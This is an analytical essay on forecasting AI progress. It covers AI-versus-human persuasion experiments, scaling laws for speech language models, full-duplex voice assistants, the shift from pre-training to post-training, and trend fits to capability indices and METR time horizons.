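The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching may have helped less than it appears from the table. The debaters improved by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The 4.6-point lead comes from pooling three experiments, and the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters in their own experiment was 6.0.

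The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their length and speed. It normally sent about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the restriction, the estimated difference between them was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, and the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, so the experiment doesn't establish which mattered most. But it does suggest that the AI had won by providing more material, not by arguing better sentence for sentence.

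The restriction also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but people enjoyed the conversation less and learned less from it. A change that makes a chatbot seem more human can therefore make it less persuasive, so human-likeness and persuasiveness need separate forecasts.

In a fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. The AI therefore had an advantage in changing people's behavior as well as their survey answers.

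The effects on opinion faded, though. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. They found no lasting difference in donations. An immediate effect of 13 points is therefore weak evidence of how someone will vote the following year.

### Why the results don't form a trend line

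The 2024 team put the ceiling for static messages at about 12 points, the best standard model in 2025 reached 11.8, and AI averaged about 13 in 2026. These figures are similar because of differences between the experiments, not because the predicted ceiling held for two years. The British participants in 2025 moved only about 7 points after reading a static message, and conversation made up the rest.

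| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, first three experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and issues | American adults, US policies | British adults, UK issues | Online participants, UK policies |
| Control group | No message | No persuasive conversation | Non-political chat with an AI |
| Format | One message of about 200 words | Conversation, 9 minutes on average | Conversation, typically 14 minutes |
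| Measure of scale | Number of parameters | Estimated training compute | None |
| Main result | 1.26 points per log unit of size | 1.59 points per tenfold compute | 8.2-point lead over laypeople, 4.6 over elite debaters |

The difference in each row can change the result. Americans may hold firmer or looser views on the electoral college than Britons do on their own issues, and within the 2024 experiment, the benefit of model size varied considerably between policies. The control group matters because chatting with an AI about anything might slightly change how people answer the next question. Comparing against people who had a non-political chat removes that influence, but using a control group that did nothing leaves it in.

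The slopes also use different units. The 2024 slope is 1.26 points for a 2.72-fold increase in model size, and the later one is 1.59 points for a tenfold increase in compute, so the larger figure doesn't show that the benefit of scale grew. Comparing them requires knowing how much of the extra compute went into making the models larger. If model size and training text grow together, as Hoffmann's team recommended, tenfold compute makes a model about 3.2 times larger, and the 2024 slope converts to about 1.5 points. If every model trains on the same amount of text, tenfold compute makes the model ten times larger, and the 2024 slope converts to 2.9 points. Depending on the conversion, the benefit of scale either hardly changed between the experiments or fell by nearly half.

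The 2026 results don't belong on the same axis, because the AI's 8.2-point lead over human persuaders would shrink if the people got better, even if the AI stayed the same. The researchers also didn't test a series of models from small to large, so their results can't confirm or refute either slope.

### What survived, and what a slope can forecast

The finding of diminishing returns held up best. In the 2025 conversations, persuasion again rose by roughly the same amount each time scale was multiplied by a given factor, and a more flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This also counts against an imminent ceiling in conversation, at least for models with uniform post-training, because a ceiling should have flattened the line. The ceiling for single messages remains largely untested, because none of the later experiments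 used static messages from a long series of models. The similar results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are only a hint that this ceiling was real.

The 200-word limit may have helped create the ceiling. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a large model can use little of its knowledge in a short message. Hackenburg's team found no benefit from longer messages in 2024, but they had asked every model for about the same length, so they were unlikely to detect one.

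The researchers in the 2024 study had named conversation and training for persuasion as the two things that might make AI more persuasive than they projected, and within about a year both did. They hadn't claimed that AI persuasion in general was near its peak, and the later results showed that it wasn't. Their projection was reasonable for the method they tested, but it was a poor basis for predicting how persuasive AI could become with other methods.

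A slope for scale is useful when everything else stays fixed. A developer who uses the same post-training, prompt and format on a model with ten times the compute can expect about 1.8 more points of persuasion in conversation, on average across issues. She can compare that gain with the gain from a reward model, which added 2.3 points for Llama but required the chatbot to write at least 12 replies for each one it sent.

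The trend with scale is much less useful for predicting how persuasive the best chatbot of 2030 will be. If compute grew fivefold a year for four years, the overall slope would predict a gain of 4.4 points. The slope for models with their developers' own post-training, which are the ones most people use, would predict a gain of 0.9 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.3 to a gain of 5.2. A single update like the one to GPT-4o could throw either forecast off by 3.5 points, and the slope can't predict when such updates will come or whether they will make a model more or less persuasive. Forecasting them would require a record of many updates to models of constant size, and these experiments include only one.

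## When the method changes: speech models and the shift beyond pre-training

Anyone who bases a forecast on "continued scaling" has to specify what developers will scale. In speech, researchers projected how one training method would improve with more compute, and the strongest later results came from a different method. In text, OpenAI released a flagship model in 2025 that probably took less compute to train than the one before it.

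### Learning language from sound alone

Some researchers want machines to learn language as children do before they can read, from speech alone. In 2024, Cuervo and Marxer trained over 50 models on recorded speech without text and estimated how far "our current methods" would have to scale to match the English of text models. Their projection explicitly assumed that the methods would stay the same.

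A separate network first turned each second of audio into 25 tokens, each representing one of 500 sound units. The speech models then learned to predict the next unit, as a text model predicts the next word. They had between 20 million and 823 million parameters, and the full training collection held about 160,000 hours of English speech.

Three tests measured what the models had learned. In each, the model gets two options and should give the correct one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The grammar test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. The other two tests pair the real ending of a short story with a wrong one. The wrong ending comes from an unrelated story in the easier test, while rejecting it in the harder test takes common sense.

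Until they neared their maximum, scores followed a power law, rising in proportion to C^g, where C is training compute. For grammar, g was 0.066 for text models and 0.021 for speech models. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies a text model's score by 10^0.066, or 1.16. If k is the increase in compute that does the same for a speech model, then

k^0.021 = 10^0.066, so k = 10^(0.066/0.021) = 10^3.14, or about 1,380.

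| Test | Exponent, text | Exponent, speech | Speech compute needed to match a tenfold increase for text | Best speech-only model | Text model with 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 1,380 times | 61.3% | 80.0% |
| Story endings, easier | 0.039 | 0.025 | 36 times | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Story endings, harder | 0.046 | 0.017 | 500 times | 56.7% | 76.2% |

In Cuervo and Marxer's grammar result, 3.14 is a ratio of exponents, so the extra compute a speech model needs to match a text model's gain depends on the size of the gain. To match what a text model gains from doubling its compute, a speech model must multiply its own compute by about 9. To match the gain from a hundredfold increase, it must multiply its compute by about 1.9 million. Cuervo and Marxer word the result as if speech models needed 10^3.14 times the compute for any given gain.

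If the grammar curve also holds beyond the best speech model's 61.3%, reaching the text model's 80% would take about 320,000 times more compute, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 10,000 times what the text model used. With an exponent of 0.025 instead of 0.021, it would take 42,000 times more. Because the curve is so flat, a small error in its slope greatly changes the compute needed to reach a given score.

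Cuervo and Marxer thought any such extrapolation would be optimistic, partly because scores rise more slowly as they near their maximum. But a later team at Apple pointed out that Cuervo and Marxer had used the same training settings at every compute budget. This makes scaling look less efficient than it could be, so their estimate of the compute required may be too high.

In one side experiment, they merged common sequences of sound units into longer tokens to fit more speech into the model's limited context. The model's prediction loss still fell as compute grew, but its scores on the harder story test did not appear to improve.

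They concluded that speech-only models could match text models with enough compute, but that this might be too expensive. They expected methods that borrow from text models to be better for most purposes, so their projection did not imply that anyone would spend the money.

### Borrowing from text

Borrowing from text models worked quickly. In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on text and continued training them on a mixture of speech, text and interleaved sequences. An interleaved sequence might start a sentence in text, switch to sound units for several words and then return to text. To predict across the switch, the model has to connect how words sound with how they are written.

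Their largest model scored 66.7% on the harder story test, ten points above the best speech-only model of 2024, using about 1.7 times its compute. On the 2024 curve, a ten-point gain would have required about 14,000 times the compute. On the easier story test, the score rose from 78.0% to 88.3%, a gain that would have required about 140 times the compute on the 2024 curve.

This comparison leaves out the compute that went into the text model. Maimon and colleagues justify this on the grounds that anyone can download such models, which is reasonable for a developer deciding what to build. But training a text model of that size on even one trillion tokens would have taken over 60 times as much compute as the speech training. The result therefore doesn't establish that machines can learn language from sound with less compute than Cuervo and Marxer thought.

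Not every score improved. On grammar, the interleaved model got 59.8%, slightly below the speech-only model's 61.3%. It also continued to understand text better than speech. On the harder story test, it scored 60.3% when it heard the stories in several different voices and 72.5% when it read them.

The new method also changed the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. With 2 × 10²⁰ operations, the best choice under the speech-only law is a model with 463 million parameters trained on 72 billion tokens. Maimon's team did best with 7 billion parameters and only 4.2 billion tokens. A forecaster who kept using the 2024 law would have been wrong about how skilled the models would be, how much compute they would take, and how much recorded speech developers would need.

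Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, examined what such models borrow. They took the numbers at each intermediate layer and applied the model's final step, which turns numbers into token probabilities. Sound units were more probable in the early layers, text in the middle layers, and sound units again in the last few. When a model was played "The capital of the United Kingdom is", its internal text predictions included "London", a word that wasn't in the audio.

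The researchers then varied the training. When they started from a text model and interleaved one third of the training data, the written form of a spoken word was among the ten most likely tokens at some layer for 49% of words. This fell to 4% without interleaving and to 2% without the text model. It also fell to 3% when five sixths of the training data was interleaved, so the effect depends on how the model is trained. The model doesn't necessarily use the words that researchers can decode, but models with more of this hidden transcription also tended to do better on spoken factual questions. Much of the interleaved models' knowledge of language therefore probably comes from text.

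### Larger models without text

Apple's researchers continued to study speech without text, but changed how the model generates it. Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, trained diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until speech remains. This avoids reducing sound to a few hundred units, but it makes the input much longer. These models represent a second of conversation, about four text tokens, as 80 frames of sound.

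Diffusion models don't readily provide the probabilities needed for tests like the grammar one, so the team instead compared how often short sequences of speech sounds occurred in generated and real speech. This measure and the loss both improved predictably across a thousandfold range of compute. Two automatic ratings, of how enjoyable and how understandable the content was, also improved predictably, but their fitted curves levelled off below the ratings for real speech. If the curves are right, this method would never match real speech on these ratings, however much compute it used. Ramapuram and colleagues warn that a different formula or a wider range of compute might change this result, and that the software that turns frames into sound may also lower the ratings.

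They then trained a larger model, with 16 billion parameters, on tens of millions of hours of recordings. It produced expressive speech in several languages and with several speakers, but still could not stay coherent for long. The team judged further scaling impractical with current budgets and data unless someone finds a better way to represent speech or a better kind of model, or developers turn to text.

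The 16-billion-parameter model received features from Whisper, a speech recognition network trained on speech paired with text, so it isn't quite a test of learning from sound alone. It reached a loss of 0.0047, below the floor of 0.0055 that the team had estimated from their smaller models, which shows that a floor fitted to one method isn't a limit on the next. The new model differed from the smaller ones in several ways, including 300 seconds of preceding audio instead of 10, so we can't tell which change mattered.

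None of this directly tests the 2024 projection, because Apple's team used a different kind of model and different measures, and nobody in these studies trained a speech-only model with anything close to 10²⁶ operations. Speech-only models still improve slowly, as Cuervo and Marxer described, and developers who wanted better results mostly switched to other methods.

### How voice assistants are built

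Commercial voice assistants have depended on text models from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of its own:

- The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models together. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. This was slow and lost information such as tone.
- Advanced Voice Mode handled audio within a single model but waited for the user to finish. It judged this from silence, so a pause for thought could set it talking.
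- GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt.

GPT-Live also passes difficult questions to a text model, initially GPT-5.5, and keeps talking while it waits for the answer. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, OpenAI reports that people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7% of comparisons. GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on a test of expert-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode, and 75.2% on a test of finding obscure information online, compared with 0.7%.

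Those science scores don't measure progress in voice models, because the voice model passes hard questions to a text model. The scores can rise again whenever OpenAI connects a better text model, even if the part that listens and speaks doesn't change. The preference result is more relevant to conversation, but it comes from OpenAI's own comparison with its older product.

### Knowing when to speak

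In live conversation, even a good reply is an interruption if it comes at the wrong moment. Older voice assistants used a turn detector, a small separate program that detects when the user has finished. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain from their work on GPT-Live that triggering the reply too early cuts the user off, while triggering it too late makes it feel sluggish.

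In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) tested systems on recordings of unscripted conversations between people. They stopped the recordings at moments when a speaker had paused and the listener had stayed silent, and at moments when the listener had taken over. Each system received the conversation so far and then the next part in real time. The main run used 300 moments of each kind.

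OpenAI's GPT Realtime, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and xAI's Grok Voice, which all relied on turn detectors, responded to at least 98% of the pauses. They took one to four seconds to respond and a typical pause lasted less than one second, so they usually started speaking after the person had resumed. Grok's slowness was the only reason it seldom spoke during a pause.

When the researchers made GPT Realtime's detector wait for 500 milliseconds of silence instead of 300, the share of pauses in which the model spoke fell from 26% to 17%, without any retraining. A detector that tried to judge from the words whether the speaker had finished reduced the share to 6% on a smaller set of pauses, but the model then typically began talking six seconds after the person had resumed.

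Of the two full-duplex models in the test, PersonaPlex stayed silent at 22% of pauses and Moshi at 39%. When they spoke, they often started within a fraction of a second, as a person would, but then talked for too long. PersonaPlex's replies lasted a median of 7.8 times as long as the person's, although this figure is unreliable because the researchers found problems with how the test recorded long replies. Every system typically talked for longer than the person had.

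Other tests rank the systems differently. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), where speakers hesitate and correct themselves while asking for help with a task, GPT-Realtime interrupted in 13.5% of cases and Ultravox in 47.9%. A chain of separate models replied every time but took about ten seconds. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest but gave no reply in 22 scenarios. Bastani and Modarressi attribute part of the disagreement to what the tests count. Some tests score whether the company's own detector recognised the end of a turn, while theirs requested a reply as soon as a silence detector fired and scored what the system then did.

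There are also trade-offs between the skills. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that its open full-duplex model responded faster than GPT-Realtime and handled interruptions better, but was more likely to talk over a pause. Small signals of attention are also hard to control. In one case in *Instruct-FD* (2026), Gemini Live gave a brief acknowledgement, as instructed, when the user checked that it was listening, but failed to do so when told to acknowledge each step of a long explanation.

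Bastani and Modarressi did not test GPT-Live, though outside developers have had access to it since OpenAI published *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* in September 2026. Turn-taking has no long series of comparable scores, and its improvements so far have depended heavily on how engineers connect the parts of the system. Knowing how much compute was spent on predicting text would not have helped anyone forecast them.

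### The sequence of methods in text

Text chatbots have also gone through several methods, though the changes have been less visible. Each method adds something new for developers to scale, which could itself run short.

| Method | What it favours | What developers need more of |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A high probability for the actual next token | Text |
| Instruction tuning | A high probability for chosen replies to instructions | Good example replies |
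| Human feedback | Replies that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly | Reliable ratings |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Answers that pass an automatic check | Tasks that a program can check |
| More compute per answer | Longer reasoning or several attempts, with the weights unchanged | Time and money for each reply |

The scaling law for loss covers only the first row. Someone who says in 2026 that chatbots will improve "if scaling continues" could mean any of the five rows, and developers could scale some without scaling others.

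The fourth method had unusually high returns at first. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed ways of training models to reason at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it required far less additional compute.

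Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can spend $20 million and $2 million instead. A tenfold saving equals about 17 months of growth in compute at the fivefold yearly rate. The estimate is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

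Returns like these can't last, because post-training was cheap only while it was small. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. Suppose that prices stay the same and pre-training stays at $200 million:

| Months | Post-training | Total cost | Increase in total over four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $202 million | – |
| 4 | $20 million | $220 million | 9% |
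| 8 | $200 million | $400 million | 82% |
| 12 | $2 billion | $2.2 billion | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in post-training hardly affects the budget, but the third makes the whole project more than five times as expensive. After that, post-training can grow only about as fast as total compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the fast growth to last not much more than a year. A forecaster who fitted a curve to gains from the first eight months would have been extrapolating from a period of catching up.

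### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks, such as coding and search.

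The shift is not evidence that pre-training had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow estimated the relation between compute and test scores from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, then used it to predict how far GPT-4.5 should surpass GPT-4 with ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. This back-test of a same-method projection succeeded, but it was a loose test because OpenAI had almost two years between the models to improve its methods in other ways.

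Even so, GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's Josh You, who told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted the gains from ten times more pre-training but wrongly expected OpenAI to keep scaling it up.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because this would have taken too much time, data and experimental compute while competitors were gaining. GPT-5's lower training compute therefore reflects time pressure as well as the new post-training method. Epoch AI's compute figure also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

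Many projections assume that training compute grows fivefold each year. That rate describes the models that use the most compute, which aren't always the best ones. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Growing fivefold each year would have meant about 56 times. Anyone who had put that growth into a scaling law to forecast the best chatbot would have overestimated its training compute by a factor of almost 20.

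Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once the easy gains from post-training had run out. OpenAI has since begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a good estimate of its training compute would test that forecast.

### More compute for each answer

Developers can also improve replies by letting the model do more work before it answers. For example, it can make several attempts at a problem, which helps when a program can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 20% for one attempt, 59% for four and 97% for sixteen.

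Without the checking program, the model would have sixteen answers and no sure way to choose, as is usually the case in conversation. Even a crude rule can help, as Meena's did. But a rule that picks the most probable reply, or the one a reward model predicts people will like, can only be as good as its measure of quality. Generating more replies will also produce more that score well only because the measure is wrong.

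Live speech also limits how long a model can reason before answering. GPT-Live users can choose how long the background model reasons, and the 84.2% on science questions came from the highest setting. Uberti and Malkani explain that the voice model can fill a short wait but "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", so their team adjusted reasoning effort and output length, among other things, to get answers back sooner. An extra minute of reasoning may be worthwhile for a mathematics problem, but in a spoken conversation the delay could harm fluency more than the extra reasoning improves the content.

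The evidence for high returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, so assuming that the tenfold saving applies to conversation would be a mistake.

### Do new methods make a trend?

One reading of this history supports any-method projections. Speech models advanced when developers added text, voice assistants became more responsive when engineers removed the turn detector, and text models kept improving after the largest pre-training runs were no longer worth their cost. A forecaster who expected progress to continue would have been right each time, even without knowing which method would produce it.

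Heavy investment in experiments may be one cause of these changes in method. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. A company that puts this much compute into looking for better methods will probably find some, and will look hardest when the current one brings little improvement. On this view, a forecaster should follow the research budget more closely than the size of the latest model.

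On the other reading, we can't predict from the old trend when a new method will arrive or how much it will add. According to the speech-only curve, gaining ten points on the harder story test would take 14,000 times the compute, but interleaving achieved that gain with 1.7 times. The next method might equally have added nothing, as happened when Cuervo and Marxer tried longer tokens.

The two largest gains also drew on resources that developers had barely used. Interleaving used existing text models, and reasoning training expanded a post-training budget that was only 1% of the pre-training budget. Developers can make each of those changes only once. They may find another neglected resource for the next method, but the earlier successes don't guarantee that one is left.

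The number of cases is also small. Suppose a forecaster counts three major changes of method in six years and assumes that they arrive at random at a steady rate. That count is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about one a decade to three every two years. A forecast for 2030 could then include anywhere from no further changes to half a dozen, and the size of each would also be uncertain.

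This history is therefore decent evidence that progress need not end when one method stalls, but it is a weak basis for predicting how skilled models will be by a given date. It is weaker still for predicting conversational skill, unless developers find a way to judge replies as easily and reliably as a program checks a sum.

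## Fitting a trend line and extending it

Because individual changes of method are hard to forecast, some forecasters plot the best score at each date, whatever method produced it, then fit a curve to the points and extend it. They assume that whatever has driven progress so far will continue. They don't have to estimate future compute or data, but they must choose a measure that stays useful for many years, a type of curve and the years to fit.

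### One scale from many tests

Individual tests saturate too quickly to show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that each score follows the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty.

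The tests can share a scale because some models took several of them. Suppose an older and a middle model took an easy test, the middle model and a newer one took a hard test, and α is 1 for both.

1. The easy test sets the zero point, so its difficulty is 0. The older model scores 73% on it, which the formula gives for a capability of 1. The middle model scores 88%, so its capability is 2.
2. The middle model scores only 27% on the hard test. This puts it one unit below the test's difficulty, which must be 3.
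3. The newer model scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3.

The newer model is therefore two units ahead of the older one, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the newer model would score 95% on the easy test and the older one 12% on the hard test.

Real scores don't fit together so neatly, so a program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to make the errors as small as possible. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting has 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same approach with different units for its Capabilities Index, and keeps adding new results.

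The fit doesn't use release dates, yet the best models' capabilities rose in roughly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending the line for three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. That increase would be roughly three times the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues also checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024. They deliberately chose the worst time to forecast from, just as reasoning models were arriving, and every later record-setting model was a reasoning model. The extended line was only slightly too low over the following year. This is good evidence that a trend can continue through a change of method, although it covers only one case and one year.

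The trend may also have changed earlier. When the researchers let the line bend once, the best fit had the slope rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. They treat this cautiously, because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. If the bend is real, the next three years should add about 2.1 units instead of 1.65. If progress returned to the earlier slope, they would add only 1.1.

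These projections don't forecast how well chatbots will converse, and a chatbot's score could rise for years without it becoming any more tactful. The researchers think their tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a single score doesn't show differences between skills. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test that used images.

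### Time horizons

A capability of 4.4 is also hard to picture. The best-known alternative is the time horizon, which expresses ability in human working time and comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. In the current version, which METR (2026) introduced in January, models attempt 228 tasks, mostly in software. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed on 50% of attempts.

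METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where β controls how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. For a model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1, the odds are 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on a 16-hour task.

One of the method's main authors explains in a METR note (2026) that the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own, and that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. Equal increases in the horizon also may not reflect equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute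 horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small gain in ability, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger gain.

The method depends on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI. This is true of METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian mention studies that found only a weak relation for video understanding and for a broad range of economically useful work. For conversation, it isn't clear how to measure the human time. A thoughtful person can write a good message of condolence in two minutes, and how long a chat lasts depends partly on the other person.

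Ho and colleagues used time horizons to interpret their capability scale. Their forecast for October 2028 translates into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so small differences on the scale become large differences in the horizon. Their paper gives the projected three-year rise as 1.65 units in one place and 1.8 in another, which changes the horizon by a factor of 1.7. Using the slope from after April 2024 instead of the slope from before it changes the horizon by a factor of about 40.

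### The choice of years

METR's January table gives several doubling times, depending on which models and tasks went into the fit. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in the table, at 320 minutes. We can extend each trend from there for two years, or 730 days. At a doubling time of 88.6 days, the horizon doubles 8.24 times, growing by a factor of 302 to about 1,600 hours.

| Models in the fit | Tasks | Doubling time | Horizon after two years |
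|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | New set, but older estimates for the earliest models | 196.5 days | 70 hours |
| From 2023 | New set | 130.8 days | 255 hours |
| From 2024 | Old set | 108.9 days | 560 hours |
| From 2024 | New set | 88.6 days | 1,600 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the first forecast is less than two weeks of work and the last is 40 weeks. The forecasts differ mostly because they were fitted to different years. But the two fits from 2024 cover the same period and still differ by a factor of almost three, mainly because METR had changed the tasks.

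A long window averages out noise, but it is a good basis for projection only if progress still has the same causes as in 2019. A short window picks up recent changes, but it contains few models and may capture a temporary burst. The fit from 2024 may reflect such a burst, because it covers the early, rapid expansion of reasoning training.

*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) uses NASA's budget to show how extending a burst of growth can mislead. The agency's share of US federal spending started at 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years, and then grew fourfold in the next four. Someone in 1965 who expected it to keep quadrupling every four years would have predicted that NASA would take 64% of the budget by 1973. Instead, its share halved within about five years and never recovered.

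The starting point is uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its model had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the 320 minutes in the example is probably too high. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes, but METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, mostly because there are so few tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the length of the rest.

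Better results can also lower the horizon estimated from a fitted curve. METR altered Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, including those it had failed. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

Opus 4.6 also shows that one new model is weak evidence for choosing between trends. It came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, the fastest trend in the table gives a horizon of 9.4 hours and the slowest gives 6.9. The measured horizon was 12 hours, above both. But when METR left out the tasks it had published, the horizon dropped to 7.2 hours, close to the slow prediction. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the difference mostly reflects the small number of tasks.

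More recent data haven't narrowed the choice much. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, reports that METR's corrected data give a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days (interval 104 to 158), and that several newer models have no published horizon. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described its task set as nearly saturated. No task in the set takes a person more than about 30 hours, so METR could not confirm even the 70-hour forecast without writing longer tasks.

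### Exponential and S-shaped curves

All four forecasts in the table assume exponential growth, in which the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed interval. Many technologies have instead followed an S-shaped curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes this curve as rising slowly at first, speeding up until the inflection point, where it is steepest, and then slowing. In the most common version, the logistic curve, the inflection point is halfway to the ceiling.

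A logistic curve begins as an exponential one. If E is the value on the exponential curve and L is the ceiling, the value on the logistic curve is

E / (1 + E/L)

While E is much smaller than L, dividing by the bracket makes almost no difference. Here are three curves that all start at about 1 and at first double every year:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
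|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

In year 4, an analyst would need measurements accurate to within a few per cent to tell even the lowest curve from the exponential. At its inflection point, an S-curve is exactly half as high as the exponential it first followed. Even there, a single measurement that could be off by a factor of two, like many of METR's, could not separate them. Many measurements together would do better, but growth has already begun to slow by the inflection point.

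An analyst can always fit an S-curve and read off the ceiling, but the answer may be worthless. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives the example of a new product whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If later buyers behave differently, early sales contain no information about when growth will slow or where it will stop, and a fitted curve offers only "spurious certainty". *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that whatever program the analyst uses, the fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse.

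*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so by this fit growth had already begun to slow. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that this comparison favours the S-curve, because they fitted it to the horizons themselves while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. They also tested both curves only on the data used to fit them.

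Later models have gone well beyond this S-curve. Its ceiling must be twice its height at the inflection point, which was around June 2025. The best models then had horizons of about 100 minutes on the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, so the ceiling was a little over three hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on METR's new tasks, or about 7 without the published ones. The change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, which is too little to explain the difference. These results rule out a ceiling of about three hours, but an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would still fit.

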